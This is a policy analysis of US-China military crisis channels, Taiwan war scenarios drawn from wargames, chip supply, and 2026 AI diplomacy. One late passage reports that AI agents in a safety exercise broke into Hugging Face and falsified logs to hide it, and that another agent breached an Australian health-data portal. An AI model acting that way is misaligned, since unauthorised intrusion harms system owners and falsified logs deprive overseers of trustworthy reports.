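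The promise on nuclear targets was a stated commitment that neither side could verify, because missile crews can enter new targets within minutes without the other side seeing. According to Kan, the US defence secretary had no progress to announce on following up the promise when a senior Chinese general visited that September.

### Was it the crisis or the thaw?

The American draft is some evidence that the crisis encouraged cooperation. Nine months after the missile tests, the Pentagon proposed regular talks on avoiding accidents between the two militaries, roughly what one would expect from officials frightened by the crisis. The crisis may also have helped cause the thaw. Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, went to Beijing in July 1996 to repair relations, and planning for the summits grew out of that trip. If the March crisis prompted the trip, it contributed to the summits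 and what followed them.

However, much of this had begun before the crisis. Clinton had started to rebuild ties with Beijing, including military ties, in the autumn of 1993, and Perry had visited China in October 1994. That same month, planes from an American carrier tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and Chinese fighters flew out to meet them. So even before China fired missiles near Taiwan, Washington had a reason to want talks about safety at sea. Perry already believed in contact with the Chinese military, so his case fits Sarah Bidgood's finding that crises seldom change leaders' minds.

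Chi's visit was meant to return Perry's. Beijing cancelled it in 1995, and Washington postponed it in March 1996. Because of the crisis, the meeting at which the Pentagon handed over its draft took place about a year and a half late. The Pentagon might not have had a draft ready in June 1995, but the crisis may have delayed the maritime agreement, much as Kargil delayed the safeguards that India and Pakistan had promised each other.

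China made similar agreements with Russia, with which it had no crisis. In September 1994 the two countries promised not to aim nuclear missiles at each other. China opened its first leaders' hotline with Moscow in May 1998, a few weeks before the one with Washington. By the late 1990s Chinese leaders apparently regarded such agreements as a normal part of good relations with a great power.

Clinton also made a concession to Beijing in the dispute over Taiwan's status, which had started the crisis. In Shanghai on 30 June 1998 he said publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", or Taiwan's membership of international bodies that admit only states. American officials presented this as existing policy, but no president had said it in public before. A shared fear of accidents does not explain why he made the statement.

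Even without the crisis, the chance of a maritime agreement by 2000 was probably better than even, and a hotline would have suited any two presidents exchanging state visits. The crisis may have made American officials more eager for both. It's hard to believe it did much more, because the next two crises also frightened people but came with no thaw or agreements.

### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had used a faulty map. Few people in China believed that, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings. China suspended high-level military contacts and talks on arms control, proliferation and human rights. The two countries had set up a hotline between their presidents a year earlier, but Jiang Zemin took a week to accept a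 call from Bill Clinton.

Negotiations on China's entry to the World Trade Organization stalled, restarted in September and led to a deal in November. Military contacts took longer. In January 2000 Walter Slocombe, a Pentagon official, announced a programme to resume them, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. It included restarting the maritime talks. The two governments also settled compensation for the dead and for each other's damaged buildings, but agreed on nothing that would make another such mistake less likely.

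On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where the Chinese military held its crew of 24 for 11 days. This time it was mostly Washington that cut military contacts. A Pentagon memo of 30 April would have suspended them all, but the White House objected, so the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, approved each contact individually. Regular defence talks resumed only in late 2002, and Rumsfeld did not visit China until October 2005.

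The Hainan incident was the first serious test of the 1998 agreement, under which the two sides held a special meeting on Guam in September 2001. American officers wanted to discuss safe distances between aircraft, while the Chinese wanted the surveillance flights to stop. Kan reports that the first joint exercise under the agreement, a search and rescue drill, took eight years of talks to arrange.

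No single crisis prompted the next significant agreements. Xi proposed new talks to Barack Obama in June 2013, and negotiators met five times between July and November 2014. They produced two memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how ships should behave when they meet. Rules for aircraft followed in 2015. A Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane in August 2014, after the negotiations had started. The two militaries still meet every year to review how well they are keeping these rules.

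No one died in a clash between the two sides during the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis. In the two crises that followed, the United States killed three Chinese civilians in Belgrade and a Chinese pilot died near Hainan. With so few cases, this difference may be a coincidence. But those four deaths were enough to make each government demand apologies or punish the other for months, and a war would kill thousands.

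### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, spent less than a day in Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. On 5 August Beijing cancelled talks between regional military commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime meetings under a 1998 agreement. It also suspended cooperation on illegal migrants, criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change. Chinese forces held large exercises around Taiwan and fired missiles over it.

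Beijing kept the embassies open and maintained contact at the highest level. Xi and Biden met in Bali that November, and their defence ministers met in Cambodia a week later. But the officers who would have to deal with a collision could not use their regular meetings to discuss one.

At the end of January 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington accused Beijing of spying, which Beijing denied, saying it was a weather balloon. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, put off a trip to Beijing that was due to begin within days. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. Blinken met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks later and made his trip to Beijing in June.

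Xi and Biden agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, 15 months after Beijing cut them. The policy talks resumed in January 2024, and the maritime group met in April for the first time since December 2021, according to The Washington Times (2024). By the time the commanders spoke in September, two years of diplomacy had restored roughly the contacts the two militaries had in July 2022.

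### Two views of the telephone

American officials have complained about unanswered calls to China for a quarter of a century. When US and Chinese military planes collided in 2001, Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing, spent hours trying to get a Chinese official to take his calls. He had good reason to expect an answer. In December 1997, as the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific, he had toured Chinese bases with what the Chinese military considered broader access than any earlier foreign officer had received on one trip.

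A new telephone line between the two defence ministries did not ensure that they talked during a crisis. Washington formally proposed the line in February 2004, and Beijing took four years to sign the agreement. Commanders first used it operationally in May 2008, to discuss American relief flights after an earthquake in Sichuan. When Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance vessel, the *Impeccable*, in March 2009, the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, did not use the line. The Chinese military did not promise to use it in practice until May 2011.

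The two governments can disagree even about who should take a call. In an essay for the Stimson Center, Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat, describes one such standoff over a call from Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary. China offered its defence minister, but Austin wanted a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's forces, because the minister commands none and mostly handles foreign contacts.

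Beijing sometimes stays silent in a crisis because its leaders are still deciding how to respond, not as a tactic. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026) draws on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. According to this manual, Chinese leaders don't respond until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, how to handle it and how they want it to end. Information reaches them slowly because military and civilian agencies report separately and subordinates hesitate to pass on bad news. Americans tend to read the delay as hostility. They also tend to propose an early call between the presidents, which can push a Chinese president into taking a hard line before his government has agreed on a position.

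The Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, also objected on principle to the United States sending its planes to China's coast and then asking China to help make the flights safe. In June 2023 he told a conference in Singapore that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stop operating so close to other countries' territory. "Mind your own business," he advised. His ministry had also blamed American conduct when it refused Austin's call that February, arguing that Washington had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation by shooting down the balloon.

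Chinese officials distinguish crisis management, which deals with an incident once it has happened, from crisis prevention, by which they mean changing the American policies they think cause incidents. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese participants in official talks have resisted improving crisis management without crisis prevention. Thornton writes that Beijing also resists because it believes uncertainty about its response restrains Washington, and worries that greater transparency would encourage riskier American moves, especially over Taiwan.

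That worry resembles the one about seat belts that tempt people to drive faster. Its logic is easier to judge when written out:

fights per year = close encounters × chance of an accident × chance that an accident leads to fighting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 close encounters a year, that one in 1,000 ends in an accident, and that one accident in ten leads to fighting. The two countries would then expect a fight about once every ten years. A good channel might halve the share of accidents that lead to fighting, reducing the expected rate to once every 20 years. But if American commanders felt safer and doubled their patrols, the rate would return to once every ten years, and any larger increase in patrols would leave China worse off than with no channel.

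Washington's behaviour after Hainan counts against this argument. The United States resumed surveillance flights near China in May 2001, five weeks after the collision, although it had just learned that Beijing might not answer its calls. That risk evidently does not stop the flights. The argument is more plausible for rarer and larger decisions, such as whether to send a carrier into the Taiwan Strait during a crisis, when a president might hesitate without a way to explain his intentions. Chinese officials could raise the same objection to a channel for AI incidents if they thought it made the United States more willing to use autonomous weapons near their coast.

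Both governments have also used military contacts as a bargaining tool. Beijing suspended exchanges in 2008 and 2010 in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. Kan notes a concern that officials in Washington gave Beijing leverage by valuing the contacts so highly. The side that wants the talks less can punish the other by cancelling them, with little harm to itself.

### The military talks of November 2026

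The two militaries have recently been talking regularly. They held defence policy talks in Washington in December 2025, the first of Trump's second term, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *美中國防高官在華府會談 五角大廈：維護戰略穩定*. The same week, Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion. In earlier years that might have ended the meetings, but the maritime group met in Hawaii the following May. According to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026), the Chinese military praised communication for helping frontline troops avoid miscalculation, but also objected to American "close-in reconnaissance". Chinese officers evidently still want both crisis management and crisis prevention.

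Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that, after Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum's title includes "prevention", the word China prefers. The announcement did not explain how the arrangement would work, and American statements after the summit did not mention it, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), where he interprets the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents.

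On 2 and 3 November the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington. The Pentagon said the two sides discussed additional channels and how to communicate quickly in a crisis. China's defence ministry confirmed the talks ten days later and counted them as the group's fourth meeting. Some reports called it the first, but a US–China group on crisis communication had met as early as 2020.

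Beijing now seems to want a crisis agreement more than Washington does. UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover. One source thought Beijing was ready to conclude it. Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian account of the same report, credits Beijing with the original proposal. If this is right, Washington is no longer the eager side and Beijing the reluctant one, at least while relations are good and the text includes something about prevention.

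The maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), officers reviewed the past year's encounters against the 2014 rules and set the agenda for 2027. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the second day of the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two leaders promised an action plan on "strategic stability" but announced no major breakthrough. They also did not announce that the memorandum had been signed. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), China's foreign ministry gave no details or timetable for the plan.

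A new American restriction on exports of AI chips took effect on the day of that meeting, but the officers in Shanghai carried on. So military contacts can survive a serious economic dispute in peacetime. They have been less resilient in disputes over Taiwan, although the arms sales of December 2025 did not stop them.

These talks provide much less evidence about a war. Neither government has had to decide whether to keep such a channel open while fighting the other. An anonymous Chinese analyst quoted by UDN thinks the existing groups are too junior and suit only tactical incidents, such as two ships or planes getting too close, and could not cope with an escalating crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute assumes in its guidelines that neither side is deliberately seeking a conflict, and notes in its manual that ending a war would take very different efforts.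 In August 2022 Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings over a politician's visit to Taiwan that lasted less than a day.

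## How would the course and end of a Taiwan war change the odds?

An AI agreement is most likely after a blockade that China lifts before anyone fires, which would be a crisis rather than a war. Once thousands of people have died, most endings probably make an agreement within five years less likely than peace would have. The hardest case to judge is a war in which one side nearly uses nuclear weapons.

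### What the wargames found

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington that has run three series of wargames about Taiwan. Players make decisions for each country, and mathematical models calculate the results of the fighting. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian and Heginbotham) covers a Chinese invasion, *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) adds nuclear weapons to the invasion, and *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) covers a blockade.

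| Series | Runs | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion, 2023 | 24 | China usually failed, at a cost to the American side of tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships |
| Invasion with nuclear weapons, 2024 | 15 | Five Chinese withdrawals, five ceasefires that left China holding part of Taiwan, three all-out nuclear wars, one destruction of the Chinese landing force, one unfinished |
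| Blockade, 2025 | 26 | No declared winners; two of the five runs with free choice of escalation became general wars |

In the blockade series, the death toll varied widely with the course of the war. The organisers fixed how far each side could go in 21 runs. When China only boarded merchant ships and Taiwan kept its forces close to home, nobody died. When China used submarines and mines and Taiwan fought back without American forces, 2,256 people died on Taiwan's side and 206 on China's. In an all-out conventional war, the United States, Taiwan and Japan lost 20,529 people and China lost 13,515. These figures cover only the crews of ships and aircraft, so deaths on land would add to them. Even without those deaths, the three allies lost more than half as many people in 20 weeks as the United States did in three years in Korea.

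Experts disagree about who would win. The allies usually won the 2023 war games, but with heavy losses. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that American casualties in three weeks of simulated fighting were about half those of 20 years in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Karl Eikenberry, a retired American general, writes in *Military Aspects of Deterrence and Reassurance Regarding Cross-Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2025) that American simulations of a large intervention often end in "abject defeat" for US forces. This disagreement is a reason not to treat a Chinese failure as much more likely than a Chinese victory. A mixed result may be more likely than either, since no run in the nuclear series gave one side everything it wanted.

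Wargames are better at estimating losses than at predicting politics. Nobody from China played in the blockade games, and the organisers asked players to make the most effective moves rather than guess what real governments would do. None of the three series covered the years after the fighting, when any AI agreement would have to come.

### Six endings compared

The entries in the next table are judgements based on the wargames and what followed earlier wars and crises. "Able to sign" means a leader is still in office and could get a deal past opponents at home.

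| Ending | Do both sides share the fear? | Is the dispute settled? | Are leaders able to sign? | Wish for revenge or to catch up | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China lifts a quarantine or blockade without fighting | Only if the navies came close to fighting | No | Yes | Moderate, mainly in China | Little lasting loss if it ends within about two months |
| Short clash with few American deaths | Yes, for a while | No | Probably | Moderate to high | Little lasting loss |
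| Long war, then an armistice | Yes, but each blames the other | No | Doubtful | High in both | Both lose Taiwan's output for years |
| China controls Taiwan | Mostly American and Japanese | In practice, though Washington may not accept it | Xi yes, the US president doubtful | High in the United States | The United States loses its main supply; China gains factories it may be unable to run |
| China clearly fails | Uneven | No | US president probably, China uncertain | Very high in China | Both lose output; the United States probably recovers first |
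| One side uses nuclear weapons, or nearly does | Very strongly | No | Probably after near use, unclear after use | High, and extreme after use | Depends on the war around it |

The dispute over Taiwan continues after five of the six endings, and the sixth settles it in a way that many Americans would regard as a defeat. The dispute therefore explains little of the difference between the endings. The number of dead and the position of the two leaders explain more.

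### Stopping early

A quarantine and a blockade can look alike at sea. Scott Swift, a retired admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, explains in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is legally an act of war and a quarantine is not. In a quarantine, China could say that its coast guard was enforcing Chinese customs law. That would make the quarantine easier to end, because Beijing could declare the inspections complete.

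A blockade might also frighten nobody outside Taiwan. In the mildest blockade run, coast guard crews seized ships without firing, and only 13 per cent of the merchant ships reached Taiwan. That would be an emergency for Taiwan, but American and Chinese leaders could watch it for weeks without fearing for their own cities. Leaders on both sides would become afraid if American warships began escorting merchant ships and the two navies faced each other. Players in the free-choice runs were reluctant to escalate, but in most of those runs they answered each other's moves with small escalations. Leaders who had watched that happen and stopped it would have good reason to think the situation itself had been dangerous.

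Leaders would find it harder to end the war after making public promises. The Quincy Institute warns of a "commitment trap", in which leaders make threats or demands that they can't withdraw without political damage. Cancian therefore recommends preparing offers that would let China claim success and lift the blockade without gaining anything of substance. If this worked, Xi would still be in power and could sign other agreements. But the Chinese military would know that China had gained nothing of substance, and would probably ask for more ships and missiles.

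Some terms for easing tensions after a Taiwan conflict have already been proposed. *The Next Taiwan Crisis Won't Be Like the Last*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations paper by Stares and Sacks, proposes that China respect the median line in the Taiwan Strait again, withdraw the ships it keeps around the island and move some missiles away from its coast. The United States would pull back some long-range weapons. The proposal is meant to prevent a crisis, and Beijing may well refuse it in peacetime. It might be more attractive after a blockade that nearly became a war, and an AI agreement would be easier to reach during talks on these terms.

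The effect of a short clash is harder to judge because it depends largely on who sees the losses. In one run of a blockade wargame, American forces sank China's submarines within about a month. Cancian points out that China could have ignored those losses and withdrawn, since nobody had seen them. Hidden losses make revenge less politically necessary, but they also keep the danger out of sight of the voters and legislators whose support a treaty would need.

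Visible deaths would do more harm. The four deaths in Belgrade and near Hainan disrupted military contacts for months, and a short clash could easily kill a few hundred people. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese participants in crisis simulations tend to explain events by who was to blame, while Americans focus more on the circumstances. Beijing might therefore see an American proposal for a joint study of how the shooting started as an attempt to avoid responsibility. A short clash would probably reduce the chance of a verifiable limit. It could raise the chance of a communication channel if the two leaders believed that a faster message would have prevented the shooting.

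### A long war

Stares and Sacks think that neither the United States nor China has an advantage it could turn into a quick victory over Taiwan, though many plans assume a short war. Pettyjohn (2022), who runs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier urged the Pentagon to plan for a protracted war and for how to end one on good terms. The United States might enter such a war short of weapons. Swaine (2026), in *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?*, says that the fighting with Iran has used up many American precision missiles for striking land targets, although he considers a war over Taiwan very unlikely in the near term. Eikenberry doubts that American industry could replace heavy losses of ships and aircraft. If both militaries were exhausted, the war could end in a ceasefire that neither side wanted.

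A long war would also involve more countries. Stares and Sacks expect it to spread to Japan almost at once, and probably to the Philippines, because American forces would fly from bases there and China would have a strong reason to strike those bases first. They also expect attacks on satellites, power grids and water plants. Japan and the Philippines wouldn't have to sign an AI agreement, but an American president who wanted one would have to explain to two allies with recent war dead why Beijing deserved a deal. Even without such losses, West Germany complicated the diplomacy of 1963.

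A war would make everyone poorer, and in principle this shared harm could help the two sides agree, as it helped governments agree on bank rules after 2008. Stares and Sacks cite an estimate that a war would cut global output by up to $10 trillion, or 10 per cent. But the harm would be unequal, because much of China's trade would have to cross the war zone. *War with China*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, estimated that a severe war lasting a year could shrink China's economy by 25 to 35 per cent and the American economy by 5 to 10 per cent. The study is ten years old, and its exact figures matter less than the imbalance. Americans might conclude that they could outlast China, and Chinese leaders that they must never again depend on sea routes or foreign suppliers, and neither conclusion would encourage a limit on AI.

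The American president who started negotiating might not be the one who finished. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a war that began in 2028, when CSIS's nuclear and blockade games are set, could easily outlast his presidency. A successor can find it easier to end someone else's war, as Eisenhower did in Korea six months after taking office. But Eisenhower signed no further agreements with Beijing in his eight years as president.

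### Victory for one side

Chinese control of Taiwan would remove the most dangerous dispute between the two countries, so it would arguably make cooperation easier eventually. In the blockade games, once China used military force, the United States had to either fight or accept Taiwan's surrender. If it accepted, China could take Taiwan without any American deaths.

The aftermath of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 suggests that the argument is wrong, at least for the first few years. No American soldiers were fighting there, yet within days President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the second strategic arms treaty, which it never approved. Taiwan matters far more to the United States than Afghanistan did. A president who had just lost Taiwan would be under pressure to rearm, and so would Japan. The pressure would be greater if thousands of Americans had died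 trying to prevent the takeover.

A clear Chinese failure could improve the odds by bringing in a new leader with new ideas. Cancian and Heginbotham think a failed invasion might destabilise Communist Party rule. But a weakened party could just as well produce a leader too insecure to concede anything. According to the Quincy Institute, Chinese officials may already refuse to lead a negotiation over concessions, because Xi's purges have made it dangerous to look weak. That danger might be even greater after a defeat.

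A country that loses a war can sign an agreement while starting an arms race, as Pakistan did after its defeat in 1971. In January 1972, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered Pakistan's scientists and told them to build a nuclear bomb. Six months later, he accepted the Simla Agreement. A defeated China could similarly restore a channel for AI incidents, giving up little by doing so, while putting every available engineer to work on military AI. Restoring the channel would count as an agreement, but it would be very weak evidence about the chance of a limit on AI.

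The terms of the ending could soften this. In five of the 15 nuclear runs, China withdrew its forces in stages and got its prisoners back. Cancian favours settlements of this kind, which leave Taiwan autonomous without humiliating China. Their main purpose is to keep a losing government from using nuclear weapons, but they should also reduce China's desire for revenge. It would be hard to persuade the American public to accept such terms after the loss of two aircraft carriers, which was typical of the first week of those games.

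### When nuclear weapons come into it

In 12 of the 15 games, the Chinese players faced the defeat of their invasion force. In seven of those 12, they recommended using nuclear weapons. Cancian calls this "gambling for resurrection." Three of those seven games ended with China keeping part of Taiwan under a ceasefire, three with attacks that killed hundreds of millions of people, and one with the landing force destroyed. These counts can't be used to estimate the probability of nuclear use in a real war, because the games left out most of the politics.

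A nuclear scare might not make both governments want limits. If China used a few nuclear weapons and kept part of Taiwan as a result, other governments would learn that nuclear weapons work. Beijing would conclude that it should have more of them, and Washington that it should never back down again. Both would be very afraid, but their fear would push them towards arms rather than agreements.

Nuclear use might not end the war. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* describes an exercise set in 2030. Its organisers concluded that nuclear fighting could stay below an all-out exchange and still be long and indecisive. In two exercises by CNAS (2024), China made a limited nuclear strike to end the war on favourable terms, once when slightly ahead and once when slightly behind. The planners wrote the first strike into both scripts, so the exercises are not evidence of how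 likely China would be to make one. They do show that a country could use nuclear weapons without being desperate, and a leader who chose to do so calmly might not want restraint afterwards.

The best case for a window after real fighting is a war in which nuclear weapons are nearly used. In the other five of those 12 runs, the Chinese players faced defeat and did not recommend nuclear weapons. If that happened in a real war and both presidents knew how close they had come to nuclear use, they would share a fear that had little to do with who fired first. Cancian suggests that nuclear talks could make progress on China's main concern, getting the United States to accept that each country can destroy the other. A US president who had just come that close might finally acknowledge this.

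But people can react to the same fear in opposite ways. Two American teams, shaken by their early losses, wrongly believed they were losing, and one accepted a bad settlement while the other used nuclear weapons. As Sarah Bidgood would expect, much would depend on what the two presidents already believed. The fear would improve the odds of AI agreements only if AI had played some visible part in the danger.

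### What lost chips would do

China could stop Taiwan's chip factories without bombing them. Chips and most of the materials for making them can be flown in or out, but the factories need a great deal of electricity. In a complete blockade, according to Cancian, Taiwan would run out of natural gas in the third week and coal in the ninth. Chipmakers get priority for power in the model, so they would keep going until the coal ran out and then almost stop. With better preparation, they would still be working at half their usual rate in week 12. If China bombed the power grid, they would stop much sooner. In one run with such bombing, electricity production fell to zero in week five. The length of the war and the state of the grid therefore matter more for chip production than who wins.

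If production stopped for years, both countries would build AI more slowly. The gap between them might also narrow, because the United States buys far more of Taiwan's advanced chips than China does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 million advanced AI chips and China has 2 million, a ratio of 5 to 1:

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added each year in peace | 5 million | 0.5 million | |
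| Total after two years of peace | 20 million | 3 million | 6.7 to 1 |
| Added each year without Taiwan | 0.5 million | 0.4 million | |
| Total after two years without Taiwan | 11 million | 2.8 million | 3.9 to 1 |

A narrower gap could make a limit easier to accept. Washington would have a smaller lead to protect, and a limit would no longer lock Beijing in so far behind. The missile talks of 1969 to 1972 succeeded only once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. A limit on future AI training might also seem to require little sacrifice for a few years, because neither country would yet have the resources to do what it forbade.

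The same shortage would make each chip harder to give up. Suppose a treaty required both countries to scrap a tenth of their chips, and China then cheated. In the peacetime example, the United States would need about five months to replace the 2 million chips it had scrapped. After the war, it would need more than two years to replace 1.1 million. Generals would want those chips for targeting, code-breaking and drones, and would argue against giving them up during a shortage.

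A war would also make inspection harder. A country that had used its data centres for the war effort would expect the enemy to bomb them, so it would scatter or hide them. It would fear that the enemy could use an inspector's list of locations to choose targets. Putin made a similar complaint about American inspections of Russian bomber bases.

For the first two or three years, the military value of scarce chips would probably outweigh the advantage of a narrower gap, because governments would still fear renewed fighting and the shortage would be at its worst. That could change later in the five-year period, shortly before new factories opened, if both governments expected the next race to be expensive and close, but not if one side expected to rebuild much faster. The United States has a head start in rebuilding because TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, already makes advanced chips in Arizona.

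If China took control of Taiwan, it could capture the chip factories and still struggle to produce the best chips. The factories rely on machines, software and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and on engineers who might leave. Beijing would badly want those supplies, and Washington might in theory trade them for limits on AI. After such a defeat, though, Washington would more likely refuse to supply anything.

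### Which ending is most like Cuba, and which like Korea?

The closest match to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a quarantine or blockade that China lifts after the two navies have nearly fought. Kennedy also blockaded an island, and he called it a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. Both leaders would still be in office, few or no people would have died, and each leader would know that the other had held back. But two of the conditions that helped in 1963 would still be missing after the crisis, a finished draft agreement and an easy way to verify compliance.

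The strongest objection to this comparison is that the Cuban crisis settled the dispute that caused it. Khrushchev removed the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. If China lifted a blockade, it would still claim Taiwan and could try again with a larger fleet. The crises of 1995–96 and 2022, when China also put military pressure on Taiwan and then stopped, may be better guides, and they mostly led to the repair of broken contacts. A war in which nuclear weapons were nearly used would come closer to the terror of 1962, but the two governments would have to bargain after thousands of deaths, which Kennedy and Khrushchev did not. A called-off blockade is still the closest match, though an ordinary one would probably achieve less than the Cuban crisis did.

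A long war that ends in an armistice looks most like Korea, especially if China holds part of Taiwan when the fighting stops, as it did in a third of the nuclear runs. Two armies would face each other across a ceasefire line. Each government would call the result a success and would have promised its public to recover or defend the rest. Emergency sanctions would probably last for years, as the American trade ban did after 1950.

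There are good reasons to expect relations to recover faster than they did after the Korean War. In 1950 Washington did not recognise the government in Beijing and hardly traded with it. Today the two countries have embassies, a generation of officials who know one another, and an AI channel that they could reopen. They also share the danger from AI, as they shared a fear of the Soviet Union when the freeze after Korea ended. A stalemate could even lead to agreements, as it did for Egypt and Israel after their 1973 war, but the United States paid those countries and guaranteed their agreements, and no country could do that for the United States and China. The freeze might well be shorter than the nearly 19 years that followed the Korean armistice, but even half that would be too long for an agreement within five years of the start of the war.

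## What have AI scares produced without a war?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and both had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described a broader promise about military AI, but it did not appear in Beijing's published account. The two governments got this far without a war, although a scare about AI itself probably helped. These results are the baseline for judging whether a war over Taiwan would lead to further agreements.

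### From Geneva to Mythos

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023, they authorised talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel. The talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four attendees told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology. A Chinese delegate might reply that the Americans wanted to discuss a hypothetical danger but not the restrictions already hurting China.

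Six months later, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed on their statement about nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) gives a narrower version, in which humans always make the final decision to use the weapons. Under that wording, either military could still use AI to spot incoming missiles or recommend targets. The narrower version is probably more reliable, because Daniel Remler, who co-wrote the paper, led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks. He and Jacob Stokes, his co-author, say the promise took a year of "grinding diplomacy" and don't mention any scare that prompted it.

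The talks then lapsed. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue them and met little interest. The big AI shock of early 2025 was DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot much closer to American systems than most people in Washington had expected. It seems to have increased American officials' fear of China but not of AI. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the Chinese side raised AI as an area for cooperation. According to CNAS, the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no talks had followed by the next spring.

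In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld because of its capabilities. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into the systems of banks, hospitals and government departments. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official confirmed to reporters that the White House wanted one. Sullivan, who had found the same administration uninterested 18 months earlier, said its attitude had changed within weeks.

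There is better evidence of alarm in Washington than in Beijing. Remler reports that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which sounds more like a fear of losing the race than a fear of AI. Some leaders of Chinese AI laboratories had already said they might never catch up because they had too little computing power. Someone with either fear might welcome a dialogue with Washington, whether to ask for safeguards on AI or for chips to catch up.

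### The summer's incidents and the September agreement

Trump and Xi did not settle in May on a channel that would cover AI accidents, and such an accident happened over the summer. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report relayed by the US government broadcaster Voice of America. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

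Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had spent part of the preparatory meetings the weekend before on creating an incident channel. Both governments then published lists of results. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) lists AI seventh, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta.

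The two lists match in substance. Both include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another session by the end of November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. Since both governments called the November session the "next" one, their officials had evidently talked at least once already. However, the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

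Neither president sounded newly committed to AI safety that week. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*, Xi told him that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other". Xi also wanted joint work against misuse of AI, but his remark about guarding against each other was very likely a complaint about export controls, which his delegation had raised in Geneva.

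### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out Washington's aims for the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

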